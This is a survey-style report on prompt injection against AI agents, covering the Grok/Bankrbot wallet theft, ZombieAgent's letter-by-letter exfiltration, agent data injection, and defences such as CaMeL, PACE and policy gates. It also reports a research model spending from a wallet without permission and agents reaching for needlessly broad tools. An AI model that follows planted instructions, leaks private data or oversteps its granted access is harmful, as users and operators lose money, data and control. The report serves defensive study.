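| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent), January 2026 | Content from a connected app | Requests to prepared web addresses | Data from connected apps |
| Grok, August 2026 | A web page | A request to the attacker's web address | Chats and personal information |

In the GitHub case, a developer asked an assistant to check open issues, and a planted issue led it to publish private data. The assistant used only permissions it already had, and The Hacker News calls the flaw a design problem with no clean patch. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and Reprompt, and The Hacker News reports no known real-world abuse of EchoLeak. Grok was still leaking data in August, two months after the flaw was first reported to its developer.

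In the Reprompt attack, the victim clicked a genuine Copilot link that contained the attacker's instruction, and Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server. This gave an outsider unusually good feedback, because the server could choose each request based on Copilot's previous answer, even after the victim had closed the chat. Copilot's safeguards against leaks covered only the first request. In practice, an attacker could take only what Copilot could read for that user, although Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, said there was no limit. The flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

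ZombieAgent shows how an attacker can extract data one character at a time. The attacker gave ChatGPT a list of web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the address for each character in turn. With 37 addresses, each request carries at most log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, which is far less than a long web address can hold. Nine requests are still enough to send a nine-digit phone number. A rule against composing new addresses would not have stopped this, because the attacker had composed them in advance. ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they would remain after the conversation ended.

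### A real theft through two agents

The clearest real loss involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that trades and transfers cryptocurrency in response to ordinary messages. Bankrbot's platform, Bankr, creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

1. The attacker first needed a wallet with extensive transfer rights. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that a membership token widened those rights, and other accounts say the attacker had sent the token as a gift.
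2. The attacker posted a coded message on X. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot.
3. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion tokens to the attacker.

The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr later said it had recovered about 80% of the funds, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 missing. Some details remain uncertain because the original message is no longer online. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses "reportedly" for most of the steps, including the transfer.

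In the theft, Grok only wrote a reply, but Bankrbot was reading Grok's replies and could move money. What an agent can bring about therefore also depends on how other software uses its text. Bankrbot was a confused deputy because it used the authority of Grok's account on a stranger's behalf.

Bankr had blocked commands in Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but had not carried the block over to the latest version of its agent, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr added a block after the theft.

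Later that month, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports losses of up to $150,000 from a single wallet but gives no confirmed total. The founder of the security company SlowMist blamed prompt injection that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, but one victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys by other means. If the victim is right, the attacker may not have needed an agent, so this case isn't a confirmed loss from injection.

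Researchers at Salt Labs got the agent Manus to run their code by sending an email to an inbox connected to it, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus decoded hidden content in the email and ran it on a server, warning the owner only afterwards. The code was harmless, and the flaw has since been patched.

### False facts and the right goal

An attacker can also cause a wrong action without giving the agent a new goal. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide an agent's context into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. In an email, for example, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service supplies it, while the body is untrusted because the sender writes it.

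Suppose the attacker adds text *A* to the untrusted data. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* were an instruction:

LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ)

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* were trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ + *A*, *D*ᵤ)

This can happen because the model infers where each piece of data begins and ends from punctuation and labels, while ordinary software reads those marks by exact rules. Text in a message body that roughly imitates a second email can therefore make the model treat it as a real email from a sender the attacker chose.

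Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on shipped products.

| Agents | What the user asked for | What the attacker falsified | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | A summary of product reviews | The identity of a button on the page | Clicked "Buy Now" |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A fix recommended by a project's maintainer | The author of a comment | Ran a stranger's command |
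| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A review of new code, then a merge if it was safe | The record of what the code contained | Merged malicious code it had not read |

In these attacks, the agent keeps working on the user's task throughout but still takes an unauthorised action, so "goal hijacking" doesn't describe them well. At the shop, a customer might write a delivery note that resembles the warehouse's record of a returned parcel. The agent would pay a refund because its instructions are to refund returned parcels.

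Human approval gave little protection in the demonstrations. Claude in Chrome asked for approval before clicking, but didn't say which button it would click or why. The coding agents explained their commands, but the explanations relied on the same false information as the commands.

In tests on AgentDojo's simulated tasks with GPT-5.2, agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of cases and ordinary injection in 0.2%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Choi and colleagues wrote the new injections themselves but took the ordinary ones from AgentDojo's existing collection, and model makers have had since 2024 to train against such attacks. An attack could also count as successful if it produced a false answer rather than a harmful action. Still, this is good evidence that a model can resist planted instructions and still rely on planted facts.

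The attacker must know how the agent formats its data. Anyone can read an open-source tool's format in its code. For the hidden formats that mark tool calls, the researchers got the models to output them. This shows more clearly than the tests with stolen system prompts that extraction can help an attacker act, because the fake review record had to imitate the extracted format.

Choi told The Hacker News in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works, but that the team had not heard of any fix. The Hacker News did not know of any real attackers using it.

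Many software companies publish a file called llms.txt, which tells agents how to install their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the security company Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 outdated or mistaken references to software packages. Anyone could claim some of the abandoned package names. Pandex did so and published its own test code under them, and an agent ran it within four minutes. When asked only to build a project from a vendor's documentation, two GPT-5 models ran the code in at least 90% of tests and Claude Opus 4.8 ran it in 30%. Pandex also found one case in which someone had used the same trick to distribute real malware, though it's unclear from the article whether anyone suffered a loss.

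### Instructions planted on the open web

Surveys of web pages count planted instructions whether or not any agent has obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections across their three sources. More than half (8,469) were instructions to produce junk output, such as random numbers. Only 157 were attempts to inject commands, for instance to delete files or database tables, and 13 were attempts to obtain private data. Nine of those 13 were requests for the system prompt.

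Commands were therefore about 12 times as common as attempts to obtain data, but this ratio is weak evidence of the balance of risk, because a crude request for data is unlikely to succeed without a way to send the data out. Khodayari and colleagues also found that site owners had placed 78.4% of the injections themselves, while users had placed only 1.4%, for instance in comments. The shop is in the opposite situation because its customers write much of the text its agent reads.

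In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search of public web pages, which found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or destroy files. Google's researchers judged that these were mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, and saw few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published. The search left out most social media, where the attack on Grok took place.

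The security company Forcepoint published ten examples the same week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, sorts them by intent:

- Five aimed only to change or suppress what an AI system writes, for example by making it recommend a particular person's services.
- Four sought an action. One tried to delete files, one to open an administrator's page, one to send $5,000 through PayPal, and one to make a donation.
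- One asked for a secret API key.

Sewani writes that a real-world action follows in every case, but doesn't name any victim or any agent that complied. The PayPal example specifies the exact amount its author wanted, but that isn't evidence that anyone paid. The request for an API key also included an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", a term from security puzzles, so it may have been part of a game. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought that repeated wording across sites suggested shared tools.

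More serious attempts have appeared since. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. These reports are good evidence that attackers intend to steal, but not that they have succeeded.

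### Reports since September

Attackers have also begun to add injections to ordinary phishing emails. In October, the security company Barracuda described a real campaign whose emails carried a malicious attachment for the reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. If the assistant followed them, its summary could present the email as urgent or legitimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false request to its summary, asking to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who believed the summary might pay the attacker.

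Several other reports from this period describe losses or leaks that resemble the results of injection but have not been traced to it. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reported in September that a ChatGPT user lost about $2.1 million in cryptocurrency in June after following a link to a fake site. The user personally approved unlimited withdrawals, and the article doesn't show that anyone had injected text into ChatGPT. According to Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026), an agent exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending to colleagues on Slack in October because several agents shared one cloud computer.

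*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), also published in October, described how an OpenAI research model used a wallet without permission to pay fees on a test network. The tokens had little real value, and the model was trying to finish its assigned task. The last two cases, a leak and an unauthorised action, had no known attacker. Tighter permissions could have prevented either, but a filter for malicious text would have had nothing to detect.

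### Which attacks become public

Published demonstrations show that an attack can work, but rarely show how often it would succeed. Researchers also have more reason to publish a new kind of flaw than another example of a familiar one, and many wait until the vendor has a fix. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams disclosed four different attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026. This cluster may reflect how many researchers were looking for flaws, and doesn't show that criminals had become more active.

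Data theft is probably harder to notice than theft of money. The Grok transfer took place on a public blockchain, where anyone could see that the tokens had moved, whereas copying a file leaves it where it was. With Reprompt, even someone who inspected the original link could not tell what Copilot had sent, because the later requests came from the attacker's server. The absence of reported abuse is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred for a leak such as EchoLeak than for a payment flaw. The shop would probably discover a false refund when it balanced its accounts, but it might never learn that someone had copied a customer's address.

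## Tests of defences that cap leakage or action

Filters, warnings in the prompt and safety training make a model less likely to follow planted text. Other defences limit what can happen when the model does follow it, such as by having the payment software refuse any refund above $50.

### Why only a cap gives a bound

Suppose a filter stops 99% of the injections aimed at the shop's refund tool. The shop's losses still depend on how often attackers try and how much each success pays. If the payment software caps refunds at $500 a day, the shop can't lose more than that through the tool, whatever attackers write and however often they try. This limit depends on the payment software working properly, but not on the model.

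A filter's measured success rate also applies only to the attacks in the test. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. They first used the fixed injection that comes with AgentDojo, then had an LLM write new versions over six rounds, guided only by whether earlier ones had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

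The filters did worst when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, as in a request to complete everything on an online to-do list. The new injections succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of these tasks, compared with 17.3% of tasks where the user specified the action and all its details. An attacker can write a malicious to-do item that looks like any other, so a filter has little to detect.

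Three defences that restrict the agent's actions (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task. The rate was not always zero, partly because some of these defences still rely on a model's judgement. DRIFT, for example, uses an LLM to decide whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. When there was no attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

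### Capping what can leak

The most reliable way to cap leakage is to keep secrets out of the context. When the agent does need private data, the shop can fetch only what the current task requires. A courier booking needs the customer's address but not the order history, so if the lookup tool returns only the address, that is all a hijacked agent can leak.

The agent could still send that address to the wrong place. Dong and colleagues found in their Claws study that models copied personal details into tool calls, so they propose a reference monitor, software that checks every tool call before it runs. If the shop's agent drafted a courier booking with the customer's phone number in the notes field, the monitor would check the booking before it was sent.

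1. The shop has already registered the booking tool, which fixes where the tool sends data and which fields it accepts. Each protected value carries a label with its source and permitted uses, and the current task supplies the purpose. The monitor ignores any claim about permission in the model's text, a document or the call itself.
2. The monitor looks up the tool. It rejects the call if the tool is unknown or a field isn't allowed.
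3. It searches every argument for exact copies of protected values and for canaries, which are unique marker strings that reveal copying. It also looks for the results of registered conversions, such as a product tier worked out from a customer's income.
4. For each match, it checks whether the value may go to this destination, for this purpose, in this field. Here it finds that the phone number may not go in the notes.
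5. It applies the strictest response that any match requires. From strictest to mildest, it can block the call, ask a person, transform the value, remove it or permit it. If a person approves the call, the approval covers only that exact version, and changing any argument cancels it.
6. It passes only the checked version to the tool and keeps separate records of what the model proposed and what ran.

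Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on calls from 12 invented sessions, using only its ability to block. It blocked all 12 calls that copied a customer's profile. In another check, it blocked nine prohibited calls and ran three authorised ones. The researchers present this as a check that the software works, not as an estimate of how well it would protect a real agent, and they did not measure how many legitimate tasks it would prevent.

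The guarantee covers only exact values and registered conversions, and it requires complete labels. If the agent spelled out the phone number in words, the monitor would miss it unless the shop had registered that conversion.

### CaMeL's plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two LLMs (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the agent to email a customer a summary of the delivery notes on an order.

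1. A privileged LLM sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the customer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined LLM, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the data in the call against the shop's policies.

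The control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order, therefore comes only from trusted text. A delivery note can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a refund to a program that doesn't contain one.

Planted text can still corrupt the data that passes through the program, for example by making the quarantined LLM write a false summary. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses them to allow or deny each call. The shop could use such a policy to stop an email that contains another customer's address. CaMeL relies on the fixed program to cap unauthorised action and mainly on the policies to cap leakage.

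### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

A fixed program gives little protection against false data if the program already contains the action the attacker wants, such as refunding a returned parcel. Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL but no data policies, and 23.1% with CaMeL and ordinary policies. A strict version of CaMeL, which also tracked indirect influences on each value, reduced the rate to zero. The researchers caution that writing complete policies for a real system is much harder.

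The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2, without data policies. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but it included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged LLM treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to an outsider.

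The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted data between agents separately from instructions. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL by itself and 0.0% with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### PACE's checks on each call

In the defence *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the agent reads outside text and chooses its next step as usual. Software then applies two checks to each tool call just before it runs.

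The path check tracks each value's provenance (where it came from). It builds a graph of the links between data and tool calls, then searches for a route from private data or untrusted text to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for the minimum-weight set of links to cut, which often means blocking the call.

The authority check compares the call's effects with a permission that the software derives from the user's request. The permission limits the call's purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and nothing the model writes can widen it. If a manager asks the shop's agent to refund $40 on one order, a call that refunds $400 or refunds a different order fails the check.

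PACE guarantees that no route in the graph can carry protected data to an unsafe effect, and that no call has effects beyond the user's authority. Both guarantees hold only if the software has a record of every relevant link and effect. They don't cover paraphrased data or a tool's hidden side effects.

The full guarantee also applies to a stricter version than the one Li and colleagues tested. The tested version can run a call that the path check has blocked if the call passes the authority check, and it can repair a call without checking the repaired call. The benchmark results are therefore evidence about a useful defence, but not about the version with the full guarantee.

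### The cost in completed tasks

Narrow permissions can make an agent less useful. Li and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer set of more open-ended tasks. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, followed by the benchmark's score for completed tasks.

| Tasks and model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
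| AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.5% / 63.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 60.5% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.5% / 65.0% | 5.5% / 3.8% | 0.1% / 63.6% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% / 74.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 73.6% |

CaMeL completed almost none of the AgentDyn tasks, so its low attack rates there have little value. A likely reason for the failures is that an agent can't write a complete program in advance if its next step depends on what it reads.

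The attack rates of 28.1% and 36.1% for CaMeL are surprisingly high, but they come from the developers of a rival defence, and the choice of attacks and policies may explain them. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, though it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt-based defences because it writes whole programs.

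PACE reduced task completion by at most 2.92 percentage points on the full benchmarks. However, on a smaller sample of AgentDyn tasks that Li and colleagues used to compare PACE's parts, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

The same comparison suggests that an agent can complete far more tasks when a defence checks authority than when it blocks everything that untrusted text has influenced. On AgentDojo, either of PACE's checks alone cut attack success from 37.4% to zero. The agent completed 76.8% of tasks without a defence, 64.6% with only the authority check and 13.6% with only the path check. Ordinary work often depends on outside text. For example, an agent can't pay a bill without reading the amount.

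Li and colleagues also tested PACE against attacks that adapted to it. The attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none of 30 with it. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also limit an agent by choosing which abilities to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If the agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. The rule extends Willison's warning about combining private data, untrusted content and outward communication to cover unauthorised changes.

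Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private data. It must ask the user before making a booking or payment, and it may not visit web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant may read any site and fill in forms, but only in an isolated browser with no saved logins.

An email tool would give the shop's record-reading agent all three properties. The shop could then have staff approve each message, or limit the tool to recipients the shop trusts.

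The rule guarantees that a planted instruction can't complete the chain from untrusted input, through sensitive access, to an outside effect. Meta says the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false statements in a reply, and doesn't replace least privilege. Meta reports no benchmark results and doesn't measure how much the rule reduces task completion.

The protection also depends on how a developer classifies each system. For example, an agent that reads strangers' reviews and issues refunds would satisfy the rule if the developer didn't classify the shop's payment software as sensitive.

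### Separate caps for reading and writing

NetInjectBench, which tests agents that help run a computer network, shows that limiting what an agent can do can leave leakage unchanged. Shayoni and colleagues compared several defences on the same 240 attacks, 12 of which aimed to expose the network's internal layout. They also ran 30 tests in which the agent had to make an approved configuration change.

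| Defence | Unsafe actions | Sensitive reads exposed | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 12 of 12 | 30 of 30 |
| Written warning | 25.6% | 11 of 12 | 30 of 30 |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 12 of 12 | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0.0% | 0 of 12 | 30 of 30 |

With the configuration tool blocked, the only unsafe actions left were the sensitive reads, but the agent was useless for approved changes.

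The policy gate is ordinary software that checks a proposed change against a separate approval record. The tool, device and configuration must match the record, and the change must fall within the approved maintenance period. Otherwise the gate replaces the call with a harmless one, such as fetching logs. It also restricts sensitive reads. In the researchers' tests, the gate accepted all ten valid approvals and rejected all 90 altered ones.

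A developer can therefore avoid many of the drawbacks of narrow permissions by checking the conditions for an action instead of banning it. The shop's payment software could similarly check the warehouse's own record before it pays a refund. The gate's result depends on attackers being unable to edit the approval records. If they can edit those records, the gate will approve their own changes.

### Whether models choose the weaker tool

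Developers might not need to restrict their tools so tightly if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in June on 11 models, with no attacker involved. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent asked about a meeting could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens emails and files.

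The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a failure if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all three narrow ones. Six of the models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

GPT-5.2 chose broad tools more often after errors. It chose one first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single narrow tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. This definition of failure is strict, since trying something else after two errors can be reasonable, but switching would still be dangerous in a real system if the broad tool had administrator access.

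General safety training didn't reliably help. One method cut a model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of needlessly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools made this less common, though they helped less after errors. Training aimed specifically at the overuse of broad tools worked better. It lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities.

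Training the agent to avoid the broad tool is a large improvement, but it doesn't cap what an attacker can do, because an attacker who controls the agent can still call that tool. If a narrow tool is enough for the shop's work, removing the broad one protects the shop much better.

### Approval by habit

To cap unauthorised action, some designs rely on a person to confirm irreversible steps. But people often approve requests without checking them, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. According to a blog post by Hyrax, participants in a test commissioned by Anthropic blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

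*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

One response is to ask users for confirmation only at steps that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether an action is reversible and require stronger confirmation when it isn't. Users could also approve a whole plan at once. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single requests. But they may reject plans because they disagree with them, so this isn't good evidence that they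 would notice an attack.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines another weakness of approving single steps, which is that a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. For example, software that keeps a running total of refunds would catch some of these cases more reliably than a person who sees one request at a time.

Confirmation therefore mostly makes harm less likely. It can support a cap in the payment software, but it doesn't set a firm limit by itself.

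### Shells and browsers

A list of permitted tools gives little protection if one of them can do almost anything. A shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, can read files, send data and delete records. PACE blocks calls to tools that lack a description of their effects, but nobody can write a short, complete description of what a shell command might do.

Developers can instead run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only chosen files and network addresses. The sandbox applies the same limits to every command, so the user doesn't need to approve each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%.

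Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability. A configuration mistake can also remove the cap without anyone noticing.

Most of the tests above used tools with specific functions, so they give little evidence about shells. There is some evidence for web tasks. On the WASP benchmark, the most effective attacks succeeded between 4.8% and 19.0% of the time, depending on the model. PACE reduced this to between 0% and 7.1%, and the agents also completed more tasks.

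Limiting which accounts a browser can use matters more than limiting what it can click. If the shop's agent browses in a sandbox that isn't signed in to the payment system and can't reach the customer database, a hostile page can't cause the agent to issue a refund or open a customer's record through the browser. The agent could still type anything already in its context into a web form, so the shop would also need to start each browsing session without customer data.
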